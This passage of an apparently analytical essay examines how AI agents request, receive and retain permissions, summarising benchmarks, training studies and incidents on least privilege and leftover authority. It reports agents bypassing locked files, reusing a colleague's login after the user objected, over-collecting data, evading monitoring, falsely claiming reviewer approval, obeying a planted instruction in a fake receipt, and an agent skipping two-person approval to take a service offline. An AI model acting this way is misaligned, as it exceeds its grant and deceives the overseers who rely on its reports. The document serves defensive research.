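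A 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo also doesn't prove that an agent has only the authority it needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack may fail because the agent never tries the harmful call, even though the defence might have allowed it. Its tool therefore checks whether a defence would allow calls that the agent didn't make. In one task, the agent has to change a rent payment to 1,200. Auto mode allowed that change and refused changes to 0 and 0.01. Progent, which writes a policy for each task, allowed all three. A test that recorded only whether the agent paid the right rent would not have shown this difference.

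Ajar did not test ToolFence, so it is unclear how much unneeded authority ToolFence allows. Its checks on exact arguments should help with cases like the rent payment, but that amount would also depend on how well its models write and review the permissions.

### Reusing an approval in later sessions

Reviewing every new permission takes time, so ToolFence stores the patterns its reviewer has approved. A pattern specifies the tool, the type of action and the required source for each argument, but not the arguments themselves. For example, it might cover payments in which the user's request supplies both the recipient and the amount. If another session needs the same kind of payment, ToolFence can issue a grant without asking the reviewer again.

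The new session still has to supply its own recipient and amount, and the enforcement program checks them against the user's new request. An approval to pay Alice €100 does not authorize paying Bob €1,000 unless the user has asked for that payment too. This is much narrower than an "always allow" button for the payment tool.

In the Llama test, reuse cut the average number of reviews per task from 1.8 to 0.9 and left the attack success rate unchanged at 5.1%. This supports the claim that reuse saves work, but the test covers only one model and one benchmark. It doesn't show what happens after months of use, when a system may have collected many approved patterns.

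Reuse also makes a mistaken approval more serious. Under the researchers' published instructions, the reviewer judges a pattern without its specific values and is warned that a grant permits a whole class of future calls. If the reviewer misjudges whether a source is reliable, later sessions can repeat the mistake with different values, because the approval is in effect a standing rule made for a user who may never have seen it.

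A company that used this feature would benefit from reviewing the stored patterns periodically and keeping payments out of them. The invoice agent rarely needs to reverse a payment, so a new review each time would be a small burden.

### Whether the reviewer's approval counts as consent

People often consent in advance to decisions that someone else will make. A finance director might let a department head approve purchases of up to €5,000, and those approvals count as the company's own. A principal can similarly authorise a reviewer model to apply a policy. When the reviewer approves an action that the policy or the user's request already covers, it activates authority that the principal has given.

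If neither covers the action, the reviewer's approval is only a prediction that the principal would agree, and even an accurate prediction is not consent. The finance manager might well agree to reverse the duplicate payment, but might prefer to ask the supplier for a credit. An agent that reverses the payment has made that choice for the manager. Such an expansion is an amendment, which the principal should make unless they have clearly authorised the reviewer to do so.

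Anthropic's rules for auto mode are meant to preserve this distinction. According to Anthropic's documentation, to clear a block, a user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, and even "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user names the branch. The approval normally covers one action.

The classifier missed 17% of overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It might treat a general request as permission for a particular step, or one earlier approval as permission to do something similar again. Better detection of dangerous commands would not fix these errors, because they concern the scope of the user's consent.

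A limit that a user states can also be lost. If the user writes "don't deploy until I've reviewed this", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit. But the classifier rereads the limit from the conversation each time. If Claude Code removes that message when it shortens a long conversation, the classifier can no longer apply the limit. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for anything that must stay blocked.

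Users also need to know that they have delegated the decision. Claude Code shows a notice the first time its default setting starts a session in auto mode. The Claude chatbot was less clear. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that under the chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, a model sometimes approved actions, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Users who chose that setting could reasonably have expected to approve actions themselves.

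### What the principal no longer sees

In OpenAI's illustration, the user would have seen 720 requests before the actions ran under manual approval, but had to answer only three with Auto-review. The Codex app still displays reviews and their outcomes, and companies can log them. OpenAI's own security team has an AI agent examine these logs and pass its analysis to people (OpenAI, 2026). The user can find out what the reviewer approved, but often only after the action has happened.

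This is a reasonable exchange for a download that the user can delete, but much less useful for a payment or a leaked file. The user also loses a chance to notice that the work is going in an unexpected direction. The finance manager might have learned from a request to search the mail archive that a purchase order was missing, even if they didn't object to the search.

Sending only the doubtful requests to a person does not prevent all overreach. In the simulated-day experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the reviewer model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who still approved nearly half of them.

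Reviewer models do much better than the people in Anthropic's study on one of the two tests of erosion. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands and, in a separate test, only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so its approval depends strongly on what the agent asks for. The other test concerns the agent's total authority, but these reviewers mainly judge one action or permission at a time. If a reviewer approves each of the invoice agent's three requests on its merits, the principal may still never have accepted the combined authority.

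For the invoice job, the company could let a reviewer model decide on mail searches and leave payments to the finance manager. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The manager should see both the payment request and the permissions the reviewer has already approved, because the agent's access to the mail archive may be a good reason to refuse it access to the company's money.

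## Do agents ask before they go beyond their grant?

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, can only decide on the requests they receive. An agent makes a request when something stops it or when it chooses to ask, and otherwise it acts without review. In the invoice job, the payments service might refuse a call, which leaves the agent to ask, stop or look for another way. The agent might already hold mail:send from earlier work and write to a supplier without asking, when the finance manager would have wanted to be consulted. Or it might ask for the whole mail archive when it only needs one supplier's messages.

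### When the system refuses

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how coding agents react when they are blocked. Models often recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, so the researchers started from 100 real sessions between developers and Claude Code. They cut each session at a natural point and continued it with another model playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's tool calls. Three agents (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each went through three scenarios per session, for a total of 900 audits. No agent asserted that it was in a test, and agents voiced a suspicion in only five audits.

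In one scenario, the user asks for a change to a file that turns out to be read-only. The agent could report this and ask what to do, but it tried to bypass the restriction in 87% to 94% of audits, depending on the model. These figures include failed attempts and attempts that the agent disclosed.

This is less serious than it looks, because the user had asked for the edit, nobody had said that the file was protected, and files sometimes become read-only by accident. Another judge model rated how far each agent had exceeded its "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would think they had authorised, given the request, any stated limits and any earlier approvals. On a scale from 1 to 10, the locked-file audits averaged less than 2 for every model.

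The researchers then repeated these audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 audits. In one of those 13, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded that it needed a workaround.

So for two of the three models, the problem was mostly that a bare refusal doesn't show whether the agent has hit a technical fault or a limit on its permissions. A refusal that names the missing permission, as in an MCP step-up, may make it obvious that the next step is to ask for it, but Lim and Neo did not test that.

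Another scenario leaves less room for an innocent explanation. The user asks the agent to open a pull request, the service rejects the agent's login, and a colleague's valid login sits in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits. The tendency may be stronger than these rates suggest, because some agents never found the file. In one audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky and switched anyway. The user objected and asked whether the agent could close the pull request or should leave that to the user. The agent closed it by using the colleague's account again.

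No published study seems to measure how often a blocked agent asks, stops or tries another route on a useful scale. Lim and Neo's judge recorded only whether the agent attacked the block, so the other 6 to 13 of every 100 locked-file audits may include both agents that asked and agents that gave up. OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review includes such a count, but for only seven denials. Codex also gives its agent instructions for what to do after each denial, which the agents with the locked file did not have.

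### When nothing stops the agent

An agent is often technically able to do something its principal would not have authorised. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks built around this situation. In the paper's example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's record. One agent writes the email from that record, while another also searches private customer files and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The tools' results contain details that make such a step look useful, but no instruction to take it.

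Cao and colleagues call it authorization drift when an agent goes beyond the data, tools, task or period that its authority covers. They tested 13 models, of which these five show the range:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Tasks completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
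| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. The model with the lowest drift rate seldom completed its tasks, so its low rate is weak evidence of restraint. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than a Qwen model a tenth of its size. Agents most often drifted by over-collecting data, typically in the early and middle parts of a run. They expanded the task itself later.

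The researchers kept a task only if two trial models drifted in at least two of their eight combined attempts, or if it passed a later human review. The rates therefore show how agents respond to temptation but are a poor guide to ordinary work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the trial models, which may partly explain why it has the highest rate in the table.

At least one model finished without overstepping on 86% of the tasks that the researchers analysed, which suggests that many oversteps were unnecessary. But when a person checked 20 of the 648 tasks, only 14 had a workable authorised path. In the other six, the right move may have been to request more scope, which the benchmark doesn't credit.

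A more elaborate setup, in which the agent plans the whole job before carrying it out, cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift from 61% to 8%. But it also cut the share of drift-free runs that completed the task from 94% to 23%, so the lower drift may partly reflect the agent doing less.

In Lim and Neo's remaining, simpler scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow or how feasible a change would be, and never requests an edit. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. Some of these edits touched only comments or documentation, and a person who checked ten of the audits did not count such edits as overreach. By that more lenient standard, the rates could fall by nearly half.

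Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. Some agents merged changes into a project's main branch without authorization, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A company that learned of approvals only from the agent's own report would have recorded these false approvals as properly granted. Lim and Neo also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded a user's authorization in order to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive.

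### Can a prompt make an agent ask?

The easiest remedy is to instruct agents to ask first. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this and four other remedies in *OVERACT*. Their benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. For every request, annotators marked the smallest set of tools that the user's literal words required. "Check my balance" needs one call, but an agent may also fetch the user's transactions, savings and card details.

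All seven models called more tools than they needed. The ratio of tools called to tools required ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed the most required tools. Precise requests led to almost no excess calls, while vague ones led to about 2.7 times the required number.

The standard is strict, because a user who asks a vague question may welcome some extra information. People judged 340 of the excess calls and found 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. The unwanted share was 93% for precise requests and 64% for vague ones.

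Zhang and colleagues explain the habit with a simple decision rule. Let θ be the probability that the request requires a tool, c₋ the cost of leaving out a required tool and c₊ the cost of calling an unnecessary one. An agent that minimises its expected cost calls the tool when:

θ > c₊ / (c₊ + c₋)

If omitting a required call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent calls every tool with more than a 10% chance of being required. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and do not claim that models compute it. It fits their finding that randomness in the models' output made no measurable difference, while the wording of the request made a large one. It also suggests why agents overreach without a hostile aim, since users notice a missing answer much sooner than an extra lookup.

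Without added instructions, the seven models averaged about 1.7 calls per required tool. The five instructions had these effects:

| Added instruction | Tools called per tool required | Share of required tools called |
|---|---|---|
| An exact list of permitted tools | 0.96 | 95% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.09 | 74% |
| General reminders to limit scope or data (two versions) | 1.18 and 1.42 | 86% and 89% |
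| Restate the user's intent first | 1.74 | 96% |

Telling agents to ask removed most of the excess. It also caused the largest loss of required calls, but the benchmark overstates that loss because nobody answers the agents' questions, so they can't continue. In real use, the user would reply, and the drawback would be an interruption. The results do not show whether the agents asked about the right things. Asking for clarification of "check my balance", for example, interrupts the user unnecessarily.

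The exact list worked best, but someone has to know in advance which tools the request needs. When the researchers added spare tools to the list, the agents' excess calls grew roughly in proportion to the number of spares. If someone sets a generous ceiling to avoid later amendments, the agent may therefore use the extra tools merely because they are available.

Zhang and colleagues also had four models check their own plans before acting. The models had to justify each planned call by pointing to the user's words, then remove the calls they couldn't justify. Together the two steps cut the unneeded exposure of private data by 43%, while the share of required tools called fell from 94% to 89%. Nearly all of the reduction in exposure came from removing calls. Justification alone increased exposure by 9%, because the models treated having a reason for a call as permission to make it. A scope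 request that includes the agent's own explanation could have the same weakness if the explanation is all the approver checks.

### When the agent reaches for more than it needs

An agent that asks must also choose what to ask for. No experiment covered here measures how broad real scope requests are, but two benchmarks measure a closely related choice between narrow and broad tools that could both do the job.

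*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 scenarios with six tools each. Three tools had low privileges and three had high privileges, and any one of the six could complete the task alone. The low-privilege tools could return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop.

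In their definition, a choice is over-privileged if a weaker tool that would suffice is still available. Let U be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and p(t) the privilege level of tool t. Choosing the tool h is over-privileged when:

there is a tool t in U with p(t) < p(h)

Six of the 11 models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

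Failures made the agents much quicker to reach for high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Fewer scenarios remained at each stage, so the rate rose even faster than these counts. This behaviour is understandable, because after two lost connections the agent can't be sure that a third weak tool will work. Still, a lost connection is no evidence that the task needs more authority, and another attempt takes almost no effort. If the invoice agent did this when its mail search timed out, it might ask for administrator access to the mail server, and the request would look like a sincere response to a real problem.

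The other benchmark, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), concerns skills, which are written guides to how an agent should do a kind of task and where its limits lie. Ten models worked on email, online shopping and file management. For each of 600 requests, they chose one of 20 skills. For each of another 1,543, they received a skill and chose the tools to carry it out. The researchers ranked skills and tools on five levels of privilege but did not show the models the ranking.

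When choosing skills, the models failed on between 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 52.7% (GPT-5.4) of requests, nearly always by choosing one that was too broad. The wording of the request affected the failure rate more than the choice of model did. The models failed on 3% to 17% of requests that made the necessary authority fairly explicit, but on 75% to 87% of requests whose wording suggested a wider scope than they needed.

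The models chose tools beyond the smallest sufficient set for 44% to 61% of requests, even though they had the skill's full text, which stated its limits in plain language. The measure is strict, since one unnecessary tool counts as a failure even if it is read-only. The models also only named the tools they would use and did not run them. Failure rates rose to between 75% and 98% when a broad tool needed fewer details from the agent than a narrow one. A narrow scope request likewise needs more details, because the agent must first work out which supplier, folder or invoice it needs.

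Written limits did little in this test, but one written rule completely stopped two of Lim and Neo's three models. That rule prohibited a specific act that the agent was about to commit, while a model given a skill's text has to work out which of more than 50 tools fall outside the skill. If that explains the difference, a principal who has to rely on instructions should write short, specific prohibitions.

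The benchmarks also disagree sharply about the same model:

| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overreach |
|---|---|
| Used a strong tool while a weak one remained (Yang and colleagues) | about 3% |
| Chose a broader skill than the request needed (Li and colleagues) | 40% |
| Chose tools beyond the smallest sufficient set (Li and colleagues) | 56% |
| Went beyond its authority at least once in a run (Cao and colleagues) | 57% |

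The model did well when the weak and strong tools were interchangeable and badly when it had to infer a boundary from context. An organisation can't estimate how often an agent will overreach from any one of these tests. It would have to test the agent with the organisation's own tools and with instructions as vague as those its staff write.

### Training agents to use less authority

Ordinary safety training teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, but it does not seem to teach them to use only the privileges a legitimate task needs. Yang and colleagues applied a published method for this training to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's over-privileged tool use fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

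The researchers then trained models to choose low-privilege tools, first with examples of good choices and then with rewards for finishing tasks with those tools and penalties for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. After training, the rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of that model that reasons before answering. Telling models without this training to prefer low-privilege tools also helped, but less once those tools began to fail.

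The loss of general ability appears small. Qwen3-4B lost about three points on a test of general tool selection and two on school mathematics, while Qwen3-8B lost about one point or less on every test. These tests do not show how many real tasks the agents would still complete.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, measured completed tasks directly. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks that it carried out in a sandbox. Each task has an allowance z_req on six dimensions of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. If z is the highest level that the agent reaches on each dimension, its excess is:

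Δ = max(z − z_req, 0)

The penalty therefore applies only to authority beyond what the task needs, so an agent that must write a file to do its job is not penalized for writing it. Attempts that the sandbox blocks still count against the agent. Unusually, the agent can also hand a decision to a person, and is rewarded for doing so in the right circumstances.

After training, the share of runs on 500 new tasks that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Total completion therefore rose from about 69% to 99%. Most of the improvement came from learning to do the tasks, because the untrained model seldom overreached. Success without excess authority is a combined score, and it doesn't show how well the model learned when to ask.

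Tu and Tu trained the model three times and report these results for the best attempt. On a smaller set of tasks, the three attempts scored 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%, compared with 61.7% for the untrained model. So another team using the same method would probably get a score closer to 86%.

The restraint did not carry over well to unfamiliar settings. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the trained model over-reached in 45.0% of scenarios and the untrained one in 45.2%. Telling the models to use the least privilege lowered these rates to 37.9% and 41.2%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on another 400 tasks, half of them based on that benchmark's scenarios, such as ones where tools fail temporarily. Its over-reach rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it, and it completed slightly more of the benchmark's tasks than before.

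In these experiments, restraint reduced the number of tasks agents completed only a little or not at all. The harder problem is that training helped mainly in the kinds of situation the agent had practised, while scope requests tend to come up when a task takes an unplanned turn. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission gates and sandboxes around a trained agent.

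## What authority is left after the need for it has passed?

Leftover authority is any permission an agent still holds after the step that needed it is over. An agent can request only the permission it needs, receive it after a careful review, and still hold it a month later. The permission does no harm while unused. But if a planted instruction or a mistake leads the agent to use it, nobody gets a chance to refuse, because the agent doesn't need to request a permission it already has.

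In the invoice job, the agent holds 48 permission-steps under the broad grant but uses only 12. Some of the other 36 arise because the agent gets a permission before it needs it, and the rest because it keeps the permission after the need has passed.

| Permission | In use | Held before first use | Held after last use |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoices:read | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| mail:read | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| mail:send | 3 | 6 | 3 |
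| payments:write | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 18 |

An agent that requests each permission only when it needs it avoids the 18 permission-steps before first use, half of the avoidable exposure. Avoiding the other 18 requires ending each grant once the need for it has passed.

The split is even because the job uses four permissions one after another, for three steps each. If a job uses n permissions in this way, for k steps each, the leftovers come to:

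L = k · n(n − 1) / 2

With eight permissions instead of four, the agent would use 24 permission-steps and carry 84 leftover ones. Splitting the same work into two jobs, each of which starts with no permissions, would cut the 84 to 36. Leftover authority grows faster than the length of the job because the agent keeps all its old permissions each time it gets a new one.

The amount of leftover authority also depends on the order in which the agent uses its permissions. The invoice agent has no leftover `payments:write` during the job only because the payment comes last. With Parkinson and colleagues' weights of 1 for a read and 3 for a write, the leftovers total 24, but they would total 48 if the agent used the permissions in reverse order. The count also ends at step 12, when the agent may still hold the permissions. If nobody withdraws them, the agent begins its next job with all four, and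 a 12-step job that needs none of them adds 48 permission-steps.

### Measuring leftovers with CreepScope

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, published in October, offer a more general way to count. At each step they distinguish four sets of permissions. At step 8 of the invoice job, where the agent is writing to the supplier and has kept its earlier grants, the sets might be:

| Set | Meaning | At step 8 |
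|---|---|---|
| Required | The least the step needs | mail:send |
| Granted | What someone explicitly gave the agent | invoices:read, mail:read, mail:send |
| Reachable | What the agent could use through any active credential | The same three, plus anything a stray login would open |
| Exercised | What the agent actually uses | mail:send |

An agent's reachable authority can exceed the authority it was granted. In Lim and Neo's test, for example, a colleague's login sat in a nearby file. Nobody had granted the agent that login, so an audit of grants alone would have missed it.

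The main metric, Capability-Step Exposure, adds up the permissions that are reachable but not required at each step. If A is the reachable set at step t and P is the required set, it is:

CSE = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

The backslash means "without", and the bars mean the number of permissions left. This total includes permissions the agent will need later, ones it has finished using, and ones it never needs. A narrower metric, stale-after-use exposure, counts only permissions that an earlier step justified and no remaining step requires. Another, Residual Privilege Debt, counts the permissions still reachable after the task ends. If the invoice agent keeps every grant, its total exposure and stale-after-use exposure are both 18, and its Residual Privilege Debt is 4.

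Yu and colleagues wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations, and compared four regimes on them. The figures are averages per workflow.

| Regime | What the agent can reach | Total exposure | Stale after use | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | Every permission in the domain, throughout | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope | Exactly what the task will need, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
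| Monotonic On-Demand | Each permission from the step that first needs it | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease | Each permission only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving an agent exactly the permissions its task needs, instead of full access, removes 78% of the total exposure but none of the stale exposure. A company that trims its agents' permissions could therefore report a large improvement while its agents keep just as much authority after they last use it.

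The numbers follow mostly from the design of the workflows. Each workflow needs one new permission per step and never returns to an old one, so the formula above applies with k = 1, and workflows spread evenly from four to seven steps would average exactly 13. The comparison shows that the metrics distinguish granting permissions early from removing them late. It does not estimate how much leftover authority real agents carry, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

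They also ran a small test with a live model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mailbox. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, after the approved reply had gone out, the agent received a fake delivery receipt with an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The agent tried to send it in all 12 of these runs. It succeeded in the nine where it still had permission to send and failed in the three under Step Lease. It completed the required work in all 24 runs.

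Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical outcomes, so the results are close to a single demonstration for each regime. Timing helped Step Lease, because the planted instruction arrived after the sending step. If the original email had contained that instruction, the agent could have read it before sending and misused the permission while it was still valid. Step Lease also had an advantage because the researchers specified in advance what each step required.

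### How one click becomes a standing grant

Claude Code shows how a user can create leftover authority without intending to. Suppose it asks to run "npm test", a common command for testing a project. The user can approve it once, or choose an option that reads "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". According to Anthropic's documentation, the second choice has these effects:

1. Claude Code saves an allow-rule in a settings file at the root of the project's repository.
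2. The asterisk matches any text, so the rule covers the command with whatever options the agent adds.
3. The rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository, including sessions for unrelated tasks.
4. It stays in force until someone removes it.

An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. If the user approves several commands joined together, one click can save as many as five rules.

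The prompt offers "don't ask again" only when it can display everything the rule would allow. The user can see how broad the rule is but cannot know which future tasks the agent will use it for. The effect of an approved command can also change while its text stays the same. "npm test" runs whatever script the project's configuration specifies, so an agent that can edit the configuration can change what the old approval permits.

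Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a shell allow-rule by hand. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which can run nearly any program. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of users with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent nearly free use of the shell. Even if they are shares only of users with rules, about a quarter of all users had done so.

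The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. We would expect this if people add rules and seldom delete them, but Anthropic doesn't report how many rules people delete or how many old ones agents still use. 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips all permission prompts.

Users can list and remove their rules with the /permissions command, even while the agent is working. Auto mode also helps by ignoring rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, but those rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who wrote a Python rule, worked in auto mode for months and then returned to manual approval would find that the agent could run Python without asking.

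### Do other systems take permissions back?

Claude Code is not the only agent tool that keeps grants. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked whether four popular agent frameworks and protocols provide short-lived credentials and revocation by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen provided neither. MCP provided short-lived tokens and partial support for revocation, but a client that follows its union rule carries old scopes into each new token. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells access control for agents, and they acknowledge that the first three products don't claim to be authorization systems. Developers can add expiry to those three themselves, but an agent built with the defaults won't have it.

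Researchers have not paid much attention to the problem either. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, classified 435 works, of which only 72 dealt with what authorises stored information to influence an action. The survey found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them during operation, letting them expire, or auditing whether an agent's authority was still current when it acted. The count of 72 is low partly because many of the works surveyed are about memory, where permissions are a side issue.

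Some public incident records show the resulting harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. It classes 44 as overextended authority, where permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually spread to others. In 28 of these, the agent was highly autonomous. By comparison, the agent went beyond its current task in 261 incidents.

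Two of the 44 show how broad the category is. In a clear case of leftover authority, Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. In the other case, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug in December 2025, and Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An expiry date on Kiro's own requests would not have helped, because the authority came from the engineer.

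Not all 44 cases, therefore, involve leftover authority in the narrow sense. They are also weak evidence of how common leftover authority is, because Wang and colleagues could count only failures that became public. An agent that holds an old permission causes no incident until something goes wrong.

### How phones handled old permissions

Phone makers faced a similar problem years earlier. Older versions of Android asked users to accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it, much like the broad grant. Apple's iOS, and later Android 6.0, asked when an app first tried to access a sensitive kind of data, then applied the answer to all the app's later requests for it. The invoice agent that asks when needed and keeps every grant follows the same design.

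Later requests may come in different circumstances from the first. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) recorded how apps used their permissions on modified phones that 36 people carried for a week. About 75% of the uses occurred when nothing visible showed that the app was running, often with the screen off. Participants later reviewed requests that apps had made while the phones were in use, and said they would have blocked 35% of them. Someone who lets a map app read their location to find a street hasn't necessarily agreed to be tracked overnight. Asking every time was impractical, because apps made sensitive requests about every 20 seconds.

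*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, measured how well a person's first answer predicts later ones. It followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, each person's phone described a recent access and asked whether they would have allowed it. The researchers treated the person's first answer for each combination of app and permission as final, then compared it with their later answers.

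| Group | Share of participants | First answer matched later ones (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed or denied nearly everything | 53% | 93.3% |
| Varied their answers | 47% | 64.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 84.6% |

Asking once needed only about 12 prompts per person and was far better than allowing everything at installation, which matched people's wishes only 25% of the time. But it worked worst for people who considered the circumstances, who would benefit most from a say in each decision. Participants' answers had no effect on the phone, so they may have been stricter than they would be when a refusal could break an app.

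Agents probably make the first answer even less reliable. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, but the same agent can reconcile invoices in the morning and sort job applications in the afternoon. A manager who granted mail:read so the agent could find a purchase order was not considering whether it should also read applicants' letters.

Google later began, with Android 11, to reset an app's sensitive permissions automatically if the user had not opened the app for a few months. Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* that Google would extend this to phones running Android 6.0 to 10 from December 2021. The reset is on by default for apps built for Android 11 or later. Users can turn it on for apps built for earlier versions, and an app can ask the user to turn it off.

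The phone's timer measures how long the whole app has gone unused, so an app that someone opens every day can keep a permission it hasn't used for a year. The same rule would do little to limit a busy agent, so a timer for agents should run separately for each permission. Google also allows exemptions for apps that work mainly in the background, and the same exemptions could cover many agents.

### What each remedy costs in extra requests

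Suppose the company runs the invoice job every month for a year. The agent starts each job with invoices:read, needs the same three additional permissions, and makes one call per step. The number of scope requests depends on when each grant ends.

| When a grant ends | Requests in a year | Permission-steps held but not in use, per job | Held between jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When someone revokes it | 3 | Up to 36 | Yes |
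| After three months, unless renewed | 12 | Up to 36 | Yes |
| When the job ends | 36 | 18 | No |
| After its last step | 36 | 0 | No |
| After a single use | 108 | 0 | No |

Even the strictest option would take the finance manager only about an hour a year for this job's 108 requests, since people took about 33 seconds per decision with the most informative prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. But for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands a day, single-use approval would push people to click "don't ask again", which moves the agent from the last row of the table to the first.

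Ending a grant after the last step that needs it leaves no unneeded authority and takes no more requests than ending it with the job, but only if the system knows which step is the last. If the agent looks at invoice 318 again before reversing the payment, it has to request invoices:read a second time, which adds 12 requests a year. A grant that lasts until the end of the job avoids these extra requests.

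A limit on the number of uses, as in ToolFence, often removes the need to judge when a step is over. If the manager approves three messages to the supplier in one decision, the grant ends with the third message. If the agent sends only two, one use is left, so the grant should also end with the job. The company could apply such limits to sending mail and moving money, and let mail:read last for the whole job. This would take 36 requests a year.

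Time limits are easier to build but fit tasks badly. Under Parkinson and colleagues' 20-minute limit on write permissions, the agent would have to ask again if the supplier took two days to reply. If the agent finishes in five minutes, it keeps its authority for another 15, during which it could make 900 calls at one per second. Ding and colleagues describe a proposal that limits how many operations an agent can perform after its authority should have ended, so that the protection doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Under another proposal, a helper agent's authority expires soon after the agent that created it stops running.

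Even a single-use grant can take effect twice. After a crash, a system may restore an agent from a saved copy of its earlier state, and the agent then repeats its last request in slightly different words. A payments service may treat this as a new request and pay twice, unless the system has recorded that the agent already used the approval. Ding and colleagues found a mechanism for undoing earlier changes in only 27 of 435 works.

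Revocation causes the fewest extra requests because it happens only when someone decides to act, but that person has to remember that the grant exists. With periodic renewal, a manager has to decide four times a year whether to keep the grant, although this doesn't help if the manager renews everything unread. Renewal works better if the request includes the date the agent last used the permission, which should already be in the log.

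Revoking a permission may also fail to stop what the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have created another token, started a lasting job, or approved an operation that will not check the token again before it completes. The paper's protocol therefore treats a revoked token as evidence that one route is closed. It lists everything else that began from the same authority as open or unknown until it can confirm otherwise. If the invoice agent has scheduled a payment for Friday and the finance manager revokes payments:write on Thursday, the bank may still send the money unless someone also cancels the payment.

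## Why might a careful principal keep agreeing?

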